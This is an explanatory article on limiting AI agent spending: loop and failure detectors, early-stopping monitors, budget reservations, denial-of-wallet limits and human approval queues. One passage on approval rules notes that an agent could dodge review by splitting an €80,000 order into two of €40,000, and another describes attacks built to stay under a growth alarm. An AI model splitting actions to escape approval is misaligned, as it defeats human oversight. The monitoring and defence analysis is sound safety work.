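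Developers can find some loops before an agent runs. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a tool that searches an agent's code for cycles of model or tool calls with no effective limit. In one project, a wrapper kept calling a model as long as the model requested web searches, and added each result to the history. The tool reported 74 such problems in 6,549 code repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. This 92% precision doesn't measure how many loops the tool missed. The tool also can't detect when an agent makes no progress for reasons outside the code, such as a misread test.

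### How well detectors find loops

In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) tested four loop detectors on 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant. Labelling had identified 57 bad cycles, in which the agent repeated work without learning anything new or hit a limit on repetition. The false-alert counts for the second and fourth methods are estimates from the published rates.

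| Method | Bad cycles found (of 57) | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often one component calls another | 25 | 525 | 5% |
| Look for repeated sequences of steps | 50 | About 115 | 30% |
| Compare the meaning of outputs | 52 | 267 | 16% |
| Find repeated sequences, then compare meaning | 49 | About 30 | 62% |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. The combined method is clearly the best because each check removes some of the other's mistakes. Comparing meaning alone failed mainly because the software treated price tables for two different companies as similar, so an agent that sensibly looked up both appeared to be repeating itself.

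The combined method's accuracy was 98%, but a detector that never raised an alert would have been right 96% of the time, since only 57 of the 1,575 runs contained a bad cycle. The researchers also report results for the settings that worked best on these same runs, so performance would probably be worse on new ones.

Some of the same researchers reported higher figures in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). They looked for failures that produce no clear error signal, using 16 measurements such as token counts, delays and the number of steps. On the stock-market assistant, a method trained on labelled examples reached 98% accuracy, and one trained only on normal runs reached 96%. On a research and writing assistant, the two methods reached 95% and 90%.

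These results are weak evidence about real monitoring. The labelling rule counted a run as anomalous if it used any agent or tool more than once, so the five-call bug fix would be an anomaly because it read two files. The detectors were also given the number of tool calls in each run, so their task was partly to rediscover the rule. Anomalies were also common, at 62% of the stock-market runs. The method trained on normal runs had a precision of 98% on the stock-market set, with about nine false alerts among some 270 normal runs. If only 1% of runs were anomalous and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 23%.

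The paper gives the size of the stock-market dataset as 4,275 runs, but the 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725.

A loop detector is also a poor detector of failure in general. Naagarajan and Streif rebuilt the method of George and colleagues and tested it on 660 runs of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. In most failed runs, the agent politely gave up. The check for repeated calls found repetition in only 27% of failed runs and reached an AUROC of 0.57 on its own. The combined method reached 0.67, but counting steps did better, at 0.716.

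A language model asked whether each run had failed scored 0.433, worse than guessing. The best detector scored 0.787, but it used the model's internal activations, which customers of closed models can't access. An agent that gives up early wastes little money, so a team that only wants to control spending may not mind missing it, but the team's customers would.

### A hundred false alerts for every four real ones

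Runaway sessions are rare, and this limits even a good detector. Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions a day and 5 of them run away. The detector catches 90% of runaways and wrongly flags 1% of healthy sessions:

real alerts = 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

false alerts = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

On a typical day, the team gets four or five real alerts and 100 false ones, so about 4% of alerts are real. If each takes ten minutes to check, the team spends 17 hours a day on them. At $90 an hour, that costs about $1,570 a day, so catching each runaway would have to save about $350 to cover the cost of checking. Most incidents in Khan's catalog cost less than that.

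The general formula is

precision = d × r / (d × r + f × (1 − r))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and r is the share of sessions that run away. For half of the alerts to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.045%. Naagarajan and Streif apply the same formula to their best combined detector, which catches 63% of failures if it may flag 10% of good runs. Its precision is 25% when 5% of runs fail and 6% when 1% fail. They conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for a person to review.

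A second check, such as running a loop detector on the sessions that the cost alarm flags, helps more than a stricter threshold. The combined method of George and colleagues found 86% of bad cycles and wrongly flagged about 2% of other runs. If its mistakes were independent of the cost alarm's, the company would have about four real alerts and two false ones left each day. They are not fully independent, because long healthy sessions tend to be both expensive and repetitive, so more false alerts could remain, but even ten would be far easier to handle than a hundred.

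A detector's false-alarm rate is only useful if it covers the whole session, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alert. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a healthy session, the chance of at least one false alert in twenty checks is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, assuming the mistakes are independent.

### Detection delay and money saved

Detecting a runaway after it ends helps with fixing the cause, but it saves no money on that run. If a retry loop costs $432 a day, a detector that reacts in six minutes limits the loss to $1.80, while one that waits for the daily total saves nothing. A useful evaluation therefore reports how much each runaway had cost when the alert came, as well as the share of runaways found.

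The money saved also has to cover the detector's own costs:

net saving = spending avoided − monitoring − time spent on alerts − value of good sessions stopped

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor for coding agents. The monitor is a group of small language models trained on finished runs. Starting at the fifth tool step, and at every third step after that, it reads the last three actions and results and estimates the chance that the run will fail. It stops the agent if the estimate reaches a threshold. Because the monitor checks each run repeatedly, the researchers based the threshold on the highest score each successful run received, aiming to stop at most 5% of successful runs.

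They measured the total cost of agents and monitoring divided by the number of problems still solved. They judged the monitors by replaying finished runs, so they could compare each monitor with letting every run finish. The table covers two coding agents on 425 problems from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are large general-purpose models that read the same steps as the small monitor.

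| Coding agent | Monitor | Monitoring cost | Failures stopped | Successes kept | Change in cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | $0.44 | 5.0% | 99.0% | −4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | $33.20 | 20.2% | 91.8% | +116.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | $0.44 | 0% | 100% | +0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | $127.13 | 32.3% | 95.7% | +34.7% |

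Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor of failure in the study, but using it raised the cost of each solved problem by a third. The small monitor was cheap enough to pay for itself with the first agent, although it stopped only one failure in twenty, and it stopped nothing with the second agent. These costs assume cached input is billed at full price, so actual bills would be lower.

On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the small monitor cut the cost per solved problem by 24% and 31%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, however, it also stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. The researchers had set that threshold on runs from a different set of tasks, and the 5% target did not hold on SWE-bench Pro. Cost per solved problem counts a lost success only as one fewer solved problem. If an engineer then has to spend an hour on the fix, that time can easily cost more than the tokens saved.

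Other studies report larger savings on failed runs. In *BAGEN* (2026), a run stopped as soon as the model predicted that the run could not finish within its budget. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Savings were close to zero on short tasks, which ended before the prediction could help. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) stopped unpromising runs and also restarted them. It reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4% while wrongly stopping 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, according to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026).

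*Continue or Restart?*, the last of these papers, examines whether such monitors detect a run that is going wrong or just a hard task. The difference matters for restarts, because a new attempt at an impossible task will also fail. In the paper's main dataset, a statistic for how strongly outcomes cluster by task was 0.797, where 1 would mean that every attempt at a task had the same result. Much of a monitor's apparent accuracy could therefore come from recognising hard tasks. Stopping runs early on those tasks would still save money, but restarting them would use up the savings.

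Successful runs contain waste too. *Termination Lag* (2026) examines coding agents that keep working after their fix is correct. The resources they use after that point are the most that stopping at success could save. A monitor that detects only failures would miss this waste.

### Flawed benchmarks

General anomaly detectors for time series (measurements taken at regular intervals) often score highly on benchmarks. In 2021 the computer scientists Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh criticised several widely used benchmarks for four flaws. Many of the anomalies were so obvious that one line of code could find them. Some datasets contained far too many anomalies, some labels were wrong, and anomalies often came near the end of a recording because the machine being recorded had run until it broke.

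Agent datasets have similar problems. Anomalies made up 62% of the stock-market runs in the study by Pathak and colleagues. In the customer-service runs, counting steps beat every loop detector. Naagarajan and Streif also tested methods for finding the step where a run went wrong. In the groups of runs where most failures came from agents giving up, always choosing the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time, because the labels usually marked the point where the agent gave up.

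Artificial anomalies make labelling easier but may not resemble real ones. *TrajAD* (2026) took correct runs, altered a step and let the run continue. General-purpose models were poor at spotting the altered runs, while a small model trained on such examples did much better. This result doesn't establish how well the small model would recognise an agent that went wrong by itself.

Scoring rules can also hide late detection. Some evaluations count a whole anomaly as found if the detector flags any measurement in it. Under this rule, a detector that flags 5% of measurements at random would have a 99.4% chance of "finding" an anomaly that lasts 100 measurements. It would also get the same score whether it flagged a runaway agent at the first call or the hundredth. A team can avoid this by replaying its past incidents and recording how much each agent had spent when the alarm went off.

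## Budgets and cut-offs that stop spending

An alarm limits a loss only if somebody responds to it, while a cut-off stops the agent automatically. Some companies have no cut-off. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports on a VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises, published in August. Of these enterprises, 21% relied only on after-the-fact monitoring, such as logs, and could not stop a runaway agent in real time. Another 30% used caps or throttling built into their platforms, 25% had built their own gateways, and about a quarter sent heavy work to cheaper models.

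A cheaper model lowers the cost of a runaway agent but doesn't stop it. The four shares add up to about 100%, so each company probably gave one main answer, and up to 46% may have lacked a hard limit. The survey is too small for precise conclusions, since the 21% is about 22 companies and even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The gap between companies with at least 10,000 employees (18%) and smaller ones (23%) could easily be chance.

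### Steps, checks and reservations

A step limit stops an agent after a fixed number of calls or rounds, whatever they cost. In the earlier example at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a limit of 50 steps would allow all 50 calls whether their input cost $1.65 with caching or $23.60 without it.

A post-call check adds up what the calls have cost and refuses the next one once the total reaches the budget. It can't stop the call that exceeds the budget, so the overshoot can be as large as the cost of that call. That hardly matters when a call costs a cent, but a single $6 call like the one in Khan's catalog would exceed a $1 budget by at least $5.

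A reservation acts before the call. The program sets aside the most that the call could cost and refuses the call if the budget can't cover it:

reservation = highest possible input tokens × input price + output limit × output price

Suppose an agent has 15 cents left, and input tokens cost $3 per million and output tokens $15 per million, with no caching. Its next request contains 20,000 tokens. The program counts them only roughly, so it allows for 24,000, and it limits the reply to 4,000 tokens.

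| Step | Amount | Left to spend |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | $0.150 |
| Estimate the highest cost and deduct it | $0.072 + $0.060 = $0.132 | $0.018 |
| Call the model, which uses 20,000 input and 600 output tokens | $0.060 + $0.009 = $0.069 | $0.018 |
| Refund the difference | $0.063 | $0.081 |

The next request has 22,000 tokens. With the same allowances, the program would have to reserve 13.9 cents, but only 8.1 cents remain, so it refuses the call and the agent stops. The call would probably have cost about 7.5 cents, which was within the budget. A post-call check would have allowed it, and then allowed another with only 0.6 cents left, overshooting the budget by roughly 7.5 cents.

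### Head-to-head tests

Khan compared these controls on a database agent stuck in a retry loop, with a cap of $0.0054 per run. The table shows average spending as a share of that cap, with most averages taken over ten runs.

| Control | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit in LangGraph | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| Step limit in CrewAI | 80% | 1,395% | No completed runs |
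| Step limit in AutoGen | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Post-call check in the agent's code | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| Post-call check at a gateway | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Reservation | 12% | 0% | 34% |

With step limits, spending ranged from a third of the cap to 14 times the cap, because the same number of steps used far more tokens on some models. The worst case cost 7.5 cents. Khan points out that the frameworks' developers never meant these counters to limit dollars, but the catalog shows that people use them that way. In CrewAI's runs on Llama, badly formed tool calls crashed the agent before it reached the limit.

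The post-call checks let through one excess call and then refused the next. Reservation never exceeded the cap, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 it refused the first call, so the agent did no work and used 0% of the cap. In a separate set of runs, an unprotected agent on that model stopped by itself at 66% of the cap, so reservation may have blocked a task that the budget could have paid for.

With a higher cap of 2 cents on Claude Sonnet 4, all five existing tools exceeded the cap in 30 of 30 runs, while reservation never did. Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's word choice, so the repeats were nearly identical and amount to little more than one result per tool. In a further 160 runs with varying randomness, which are better evidence, reservation always stayed within the cap and refused no call that it should have allowed.

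A good input estimate matters more than the software that uses it. A version of the reservation system with a cruder estimate spent 168% of the $0.0054 cap on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 153% on Llama. For a single agent, a four-line counter with the better estimate worked as well as Khan's full library.

Reservation also depends on the provider keeping to the output limit, not changing its prices during the session and reporting usage correctly. Khan simulated a provider that underreported usage. When it reported half of the true usage, two thirds of sessions went over a 2-cent cap, by 14% on average. When it reported a fifth, every session went over, by 138% on average. Correcting the records against true billing data every three calls cut that average to 23%, but few teams can get billing data that quickly.

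### Sub-agents that spend at the same time

Khan also reproduced the race between parallel sub-agents that share a budget, using three sub-agents whose calls cost 0.023 cents each. The program reserved 0.031 cents per call in every version except the unprotected one.

| Budget | Amount | Sub-agents that ran | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, unprotected | 0.060 cents | 3 | 0.069 cents | 30 of 30 |
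| Shared, with a lock | 0.060 cents | 1 | 0.023 cents | 0 of 30 |
| Split equally | 0.060 cents | 0 | Nothing | 0 of 30 |
| Split equally | 0.100 cents | 3 | 0.069 cents | 0 of 30 |

A lock lets only one sub-agent use the budget counter at a time. It has to cover both the check and the deduction, because otherwise another sub-agent can check the balance between the two. The program can release the lock before it calls the model, so the calls still run in parallel.

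Both safe versions left usable money unspent at the smaller budget. The lock admitted only one sub-agent when the budget could have paid for two. A second could have run if the refused sub-agents had waited for the first refund instead of giving up. Splitting the budget was worse because each share of 0.020 cents was too small for even one reservation. These effects shrink when the budget is hundreds of times the cost of a call.

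The unprotected counter overshot only when the three calls together cost more than the budget, so a developer who tests with a generous budget will never see the fault. Khan's library, written in Rust, removes the risk of forgetting the lock, because the compiler rejects a program that copies a budget or spends it after handing it to a sub-agent. This protection covers only a single program, so agents on several servers need a shared record of what they have spent and reserved.

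### The price of caution

Across 5,190 calls, Khan's default estimate reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, and 2.5 times in the median call. An estimate that adapts to earlier calls brought the median down to 2.1. Asking the provider for an exact token count before each call reduced the ratio to between 1.0 and 1.1, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call, or about one and a half to three minutes over 100 calls.

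After each call, the program refunds the difference between the estimated and actual cost, so a high estimate does most harm when the budget is nearly empty or many calls are running at once. In a live test with a 5-cent cap, an agent completed 22 of 40 small tasks and spent 4.04 cents before the system refused the rest. An average call cost 0.18 cents, but its reservation was 5.6 times that, or just over a cent. The remaining 0.96 cents could have paid for five more calls but couldn't cover one reservation. Four sub-agents sharing the same cap spent 4.00 cents in total. One made eleven calls and another only two, because the budget went to whichever sub-agent requested it first.

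Prompt caching widens the gap because a safe reservation has to assume that the cache fails and the agent pays full price or more for all its input. For the 100-call run, the full price was about 20 times what the agent paid with a working cache. A team could reserve at the cached price instead, but then a cache failure would push the run over budget.

Even a cautious reservation can be too small, because the output limit may not cover hidden reasoning. Some providers offer a separate limit on reasoning, which the program can add to the reservation. At $15 per million output tokens, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds 1.5 cents per call. Reasoning is usually much shorter than the limit, and Khan saw reservations 12 to 40 times the actual cost. Before relying on these figures, a team should check whether its provider's output limit includes reasoning.

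### Limits against denial-of-wallet attacks

In a September 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues combined the growth alarm with fixed limits on prompts, recursion (repeated rounds of tool use) and spending. The program around the agent applies these limits before it sends another request to the provider.

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
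| Input tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Tool-using turns in a row | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls per session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Spending per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The combination stopped all 41 recorded attacks at every setting. Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks to stay below the growth alarm. The most expensive of these made the model write long replies and reached $0.105 before the moderate spending limit stopped it. That limit is checked after each call, so spending overshot it by part of a call.

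Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so live tests are more informative. In 25 live attack sessions, the limits stopped 23, and a provider's cap on request size stopped the other two. In another live setup, the limits stopped all ten attacks and let all 20 harmless tasks finish, but each of those tasks had only four steps.

Longer tasks fared much worse under the moderate recursion limit, which interrupted all 60 harmless workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. A coding agent would also hit the other limits. For example, if the session limit counts every input token sent, the five-call bug fix would exceed the moderate setting on its last call.

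Zhang and colleagues then changed the recursion limit so that it applied only when the context was also growing suspiciously. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the full set of limits still stopped all 41 attacks. But they had designed the rule using those same workflows, and the spending limit still stopped seven of them.

A budget can also grow as the work progresses. In a test of 24 document workflows with ten milestones each, one version had a fixed budget of 10 cents. The other started with the same budget, which rose to 13 and then 16 cents as the surrounding program confirmed milestones. The agent's own reports of progress didn't raise the budget.

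| | Fixed budget | Growing budget |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Tasks stopped by the budget | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost per session | $0.099 | $0.113 |
| Cost per completed task | $0.183 | $0.123 |

All nine interrupted tasks had reached nine of their ten milestones, so a slightly larger budget would probably have let them finish. The growing budget cost more per session but a third less per completed task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't separate the effect of checking progress from that of a larger budget. A fixed budget of 16 cents might have worked just as well on these tasks, although it would also have let an attacker spend the full 16 cents from the start.

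### A gateway with one ledger

Bounded Autonomy, the November 2026 system that verifies each subtask before starting the next, also puts all spending through a single gateway, which alone holds the keys to the models. The gateway reserves tokens for each model call, sends the request, records the actual use, and checks the result before passing it to the agent. Chen and colleagues keep every token of the overall cap in one ledger:

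cap = used + reserved for calls in progress + subtask budgets + unassigned tokens + recovery pool

For example, a cap of 500,000 tokens might be divided into 120,000 used, 30,000 reserved, 80,000 in subtask budgets, 220,000 unassigned and 50,000 for recovery. Each call moves tokens from one part to another, and no retry or restart can add to the total. A subtask gets its ordinary budget only once, even if the agent renames it or starts over.

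The ledger is most useful when a call's outcome is unknown, for example after a dropped connection. The provider may still charge for the call, so refunding the reservation could let the agent spend the same tokens twice. The gateway keeps the reservation pending until it can establish what happened, and doesn't resend the request before then. But unresolved calls can tie up the budget and delay the task.

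Reservations also affect how large a subtask's budget has to be. Chen and colleagues estimate it from earlier harmless runs:

budget needed = the largest value, over all calls, of (tokens already used + reservation for the next call)

Suppose a subtask makes three calls that use 10,000, 12,000 and 14,000 tokens, and the third needs a reservation of 30,000. The subtask uses 36,000 tokens but needs a budget of 52,000, because the first two calls have already used 22,000 when the third reserves its 30,000. A budget based only on past consumption would stop this healthy subtask before its last call.

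When an agent repeats the same call, gets the same error or makes no progress for too long, the gateway isolates the subtask. It starts no new work, withholds suspect results from the model and settles any open reservations. The subtask may then resume with a fresh context that excludes those results. All recovery in a run draws on a shared pool of 10% of the cap and is limited to three attempts in total. Without these limits, an attacker could get more budget by causing failures.

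Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks, mostly in customer service, and compared it with an agent that had the same task plan but no gateway, budgets or recovery. Without attacks, the system made little difference. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents completed 76% of tasks, and token use was 0.2% higher with the system. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the system raised success from 83% to 86% and reduced token use by 1.4%. The next table shows results for Qwen at the highest intensity of each attack.

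| Attack | Tokens per task without the gateway | Tokens per task with it | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One oversized tool result | 913,000 | 211,000 | −3 points |
| Extra text after several tool calls | 275,000 | 213,000 | −14 points |
| Repeated false timeouts | 218,000 | 207,000 | +5 points |

The large saving on oversized tool results may be due in large part to the gateway's limit on their size. The test didn't include an agent with only that limit, which would be far simpler to build. The timeout attack injected at most four errors per task, so its results are weak evidence about a loop that runs all night.

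Under the extra-text attack, success fell from 57% to 43%. Total tokens divided by completed tasks came to about 482,000 without the gateway and 495,000 with it, so the defence did not reduce token use per completed task. It still limited the total loss, which matters more when thousands of sessions are under attack.

With recovery, the system completed 55% to 64% of tasks under the three attacks, averaged over all intensities, compared with only 21% to 31% without it. An attacker who can trigger a hard cut-off may do enough harm by stopping the victim's work, without running up a large bill.

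### What to do with unfinished work

A cut-off can leave a half-edited file, a booking without a payment or a rented server that nobody is using. The simplest precaution is a checkpoint, a saved record of what the agent has finished and what remains. Writing one costs money, so the program should reserve part of the budget for it. At the end of the five-call bug fix, a 400-token summary of the whole context would cost about 4.7 cents without caching, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An agent that keeps a running list of completed steps in a file can avoid most of that cost.

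The checkpoint should also separate what the agent asked for from what happened. In Chen and colleagues' system, an action that succeeded stays in place, and the agent may retry one that never took effect. If the outcome is unknown, the system checks the real application before any retry. That way, if an agent runs out of budget just after issuing a refund, it does not issue the refund again when it resumes.

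AWS recommends budgets for each reasoning cycle, task and day, with automatic cut-offs. Slowing the agent down before cutting it off gives people time to look, though it doesn't make the task cheaper. A loop that costs $432 a day with a call every ten seconds costs $72 a day with a call every minute. Switching to a cheaper model lowers the price of each call, but a weaker model may need more attempts and so cost more per completed task.

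AWS also suggests approval workflows for agents under cost pressure, so that a person can decide whether to allow more spending. This makes sense for large amounts, but a minute of an engineer's time at $90 an hour costs $1.50, far more than the few extra cents that would have let the nine interrupted workflows finish. For cheap tasks, a small automatic extension after confirmed progress is better. When the next step costs $20 or more, a person should decide.

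An agent should stop outright when it is under attack, keeps failing in the same way or has lost track of which actions took effect. The program must also cancel the sub-agents and release any rented servers. When it isn't clear whether the work is worth finishing, the agent can save its progress and ask a person. The request then joins the review queue, and the task pauses until someone gets to it.

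## How waiting times arise in a human review queue

A paused task's wait depends on how many requests arrive, how long each review takes and how many reviewers are working. A queue can form even when reviewers have more than enough time on average, because requests arrive irregularly. Ten may come in within a few minutes after a quiet half hour, and reviewers can't use that half hour to review requests that haven't arrived yet.

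Waiting time runs from a request's arrival until a reviewer begins work on it, so the review itself comes on top. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of requests per hour from all agents together. If each of c reviewers can finish μ requests an hour, the average review takes 1/μ hours. Utilization is the share of the reviewers' capacity that arriving work takes up:

ρ = λ / (c × μ)

Three reviewers who each handle 20 requests an hour can finish 60 between them. If 50 arrive each hour, utilization is 83%.

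### Predicting the average wait

Little's law connects the length of a queue to the time spent in it:

average number waiting = arrival rate × average waiting time

Little's law holds for almost any queue that doesn't keep growing, however irregular the arrivals. If 50 requests arrive an hour and ten are waiting on average, the average wait is 10/50 of an hour, or 12 minutes. If a team's time stamps show an average of only five minutes, that average probably leaves out requests that nobody has answered yet.

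Little's law can't predict the wait from the number of reviewers. For that, call centres use a formula from 1917, which Technion's *Stochastic Markovian Service Station in Steady State*, a lecture on service engineering, derives:

average wait = C / (c × μ − λ)

C is the Erlang-C probability, the chance that a new request finds every reviewer busy. The denominator is the spare capacity. With a = λ/μ, the number of reviewers that the work would keep busy full time,

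C = b / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + b), where b = a^c / (c! × (1 − ρ))

In the example, a is 2.5 and b is 15.6. The other terms add up to 6.6, so C is 15.6/22.2, or 70%. The average wait is 0.70/(60 − 50) of an hour, or 4.2 minutes.

| Reviewers | Arrivals per hour | Utilization | Chance of waiting | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 50% | 24% | 0.5 minutes | 0.2 |
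| 3 | 50 | 83% | 70% | 4.2 minutes | 3.5 |
| 3 | 57 | 95% | 91% | 18 minutes | 17 |
| 3 | 59 | 98% | 97% | 58 minutes | 57 |
| 3 | 60 | 100% | | No stable average | Keeps growing |
| 4 | 57 | 71% | 45% | 1.2 minutes | 1.1 |

When arrivals rise by 14%, from 50 to 57 an hour, the average wait more than quadruples, mainly because spare capacity falls from ten requests an hour to three. At 60 arrivals an hour there is no spare capacity, so the reviewers can't reliably clear a backlog that builds up by chance. At 57, the three reviewers are busy 95% of the time, and a manager might think the staffing was about right even though the average wait is 18 minutes. A fourth reviewer would cut that wait to 1.2 minutes and add a third to the payroll.

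The reviewers also have to share one queue. If each had a separate queue with 19 arrivals an hour, the average wait would be 57 minutes instead of 18, because one reviewer could sit idle while requests piled up for another. Larger teams need proportionally less slack. A common staffing rule, which *Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* (2018) describes for call centres, is

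reviewers = a + β × √a

where a higher β means fewer requests have to wait. Four reviewers for 57 arrivals correspond to a β of 0.68. With ten times as many arrivals, the same β calls for about 33 reviewers, not 40.

### The reversibility window

An 18-minute wait may be harmless for a code change but far too long for a payment. *SARC* (Besanson, May 2026) proposes a way to test whether a wait is too long. Its framework checks an agent's actions against declared rules as the agent runs, and each rule that sends an action to a person must state a reversibility window, the time within which the action can still be undone without added harm. If the expected wait is longer than the window, the escalation is ineffective because the answer will usually come too late. If nobody answers within the window, the system must treat the action as denied.

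In Besanson's main example, a purchasing agent needs approval for any order of €50,000 or more. The system holds the order for up to ten minutes and denies it if no one has approved it by then. The window is a deadline for the decision, and a denial leaves nothing to undo because the agent hasn't placed the order yet. If a person reviewed an action after the agent had taken it, denial would mean reversing the action, which is harder.

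The test lets somebody use a staffing plan to check the claim that "a human is in the loop". When a queue fails the test, Besanson suggests adding reviewers, blocking the action outright or tightening the escalation rule so that agents ask earlier. A tighter rule also sends more requests to the queue, as Besanson acknowledges elsewhere, so it helps only if agents gain more time by asking earlier than they lose to the longer queue.

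A better option may be an agent that takes the rules into account when it plans and so proposes fewer actions that need approval. Besanson argues that for a saturated queue, halving the arrivals this way does more than adding staff. Under the formula, this is true at least for one extra reviewer: halving the 57 arrivals cuts the average wait to 24 seconds, compared with 70 seconds for adding a fourth reviewer. But the agent must be avoiding bad actions, not just avoiding review, because it could also shorten the queue by splitting an €80,000 order into two of €40,000.

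### What an average wait hides

The same model gives the chance that a request waits longer than a time t:

P(wait > t) = C × e^(−(c × μ − λ) × t)

With three reviewers and 57 requests an hour, the average wait is 18 minutes, but 4.5% of requests, or about 20 in an eight-hour day, wait more than an hour.

The next table applies a ten-minute window to the earlier queues. The last column shows the results if each request leaves the queue when its time runs out, which shortens the wait for the requests behind it.

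| Reviewers and arrivals per hour | Average wait with no time limit | Waits over ten minutes with no time limit | Denied unread with a ten-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 50 | 4.2 minutes | 13% | 2.5% |
| 3 and 57 | 18 minutes | 55% | 5.8% |
| 3 and 60 | No stable average | No stable share | 7.8% |
| 4 and 57 | 1.2 minutes | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The first queue easily passes Besanson's test, yet the system would deny about ten requests a day that no reviewer had opened. The third queue has no stable average without a time limit, but automatic denial stabilizes it. No request waits more than ten minutes, so a chart of waiting times would look healthy even while the system denied one request in thirteen. Teams that use default denial therefore have to count denials as well as measure waiting times.

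The test also leaves out the time the review takes. In Besanson's simulated purchasing department, two managers take six minutes per review on average, and utilization is about 42%. The formula gives an average wait of 77 seconds, well within the ten-minute window, but the manager also has to finish the review in that window. If review times vary as much as the formula assumes, about 26% of requests would still have no decision after ten minutes. The share would be much smaller if every review took exactly six minutes. A safer test would require that, say, 99% of decisions arrive within the window, counting both waiting and review.

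### When denial is harmful

Denying a request by default when it expires is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose an agent finds that a thief is using a stolen key to run up $100,000 a day in charges, and asks at 6 p.m. for permission to cancel the key. If the request expires and nobody sees it until 9 a.m., the denial costs about $62,000. Wang and Rachev (2026) point out in *Operating Imperfect AI* that delay can also harm patients or drive away bank customers.

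Besanson rejects default approval because it would switch off the gate whenever reviewers were overloaded. An attacker could also exploit it by flooding the queue. Still, the costs decide which default does less damage. If a share p of unanswered requests are bad, denial is cheaper when

p > cost of a wrong denial / (cost of a wrong denial + cost of a wrong approval)

In an illustration by Besanson, wrongly denying a request carries a loss of 1 unit and missing a violation carries a loss of 100. Denial then has the lower average loss if more than about 1% of requests are bad. If the loss from a wrong denial is 5 units, the threshold rises to 4.8%, so approval would be better on average for a queue where 3% of requests are bad. Few teams know these losses well enough to rely on such a close result, and an average is a poor guide when one wrong approval could be catastrophic.

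Many urgent actions have a milder version that a team can approve in advance. For example, the agent could suspend the key for an hour instead of cancelling it, and keep trying to reach someone. Besanson's sample configuration sends large orders to an on-call manager outside office hours and denies them only if that fails. Requests to use a new supplier have a four-hour window and one reviewer, who works from nine to five. If a request arrives between 5 p.m. and 5 a.m., its window closes before the reviewer returns, so the system denies it.

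### How faster work can lengthen a queue

The Erlang formula assumes a particular spread of review times, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a formula that accepts any spread, for a team that works like a single reviewer:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) / 2 × average time per task

Here v is the variance of the time per task divided by the square of its average. It is 0 if every task takes equally long and 1 under the Erlang formula's assumption. Variability lengthens waits because a long task delays every task behind it, and a short one can't make up for all of that delay.

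Bartolucci and Vivo compare people who do a task themselves with people who check an AI system's draft. Manual work takes an hour on average and varies little (v = 0.10). Checking a draft takes half an hour, but in 15% of cases the checker misses an error, and repairing it takes another 2 hours and 20 minutes on average. With AI drafts, the average time falls to 51 minutes, but v rises to 1.25.

With one task arriving every two hours, utilization is 50% for manual work and 42.5% with AI. The waits are

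manual: 0.5/0.5 × 1.10/2 × 60 minutes = 33 minutes

with AI: 0.425/0.575 × 2.25/2 × 51 minutes = 42 minutes

The AI saves nine minutes of work per task and adds nine minutes of waiting. At higher arrival rates, the saving in work matters more:

| Tasks per hour | Average wait, manual | Average wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 0.9 | 5.0 hours | 3.1 hours |
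| 1.1 | No stable average | 13.8 hours |

AI assistance therefore lengthens the queue when a team has time to spare but shortens it when the team is near its limit. It can also let an overloaded team keep up, though the wait is long. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any company's records.

The formula also treats a review and its later repair as one uninterrupted job. In practice, repairs often come back days later, and other tasks can be done in between. If repairs arrived as separate jobs at random times, the wait before each job in the first row would be about 33 minutes, the same as for manual work. Some tasks would wait twice, so the total wait would average 38 minutes per task, and the effect would be about half as large.

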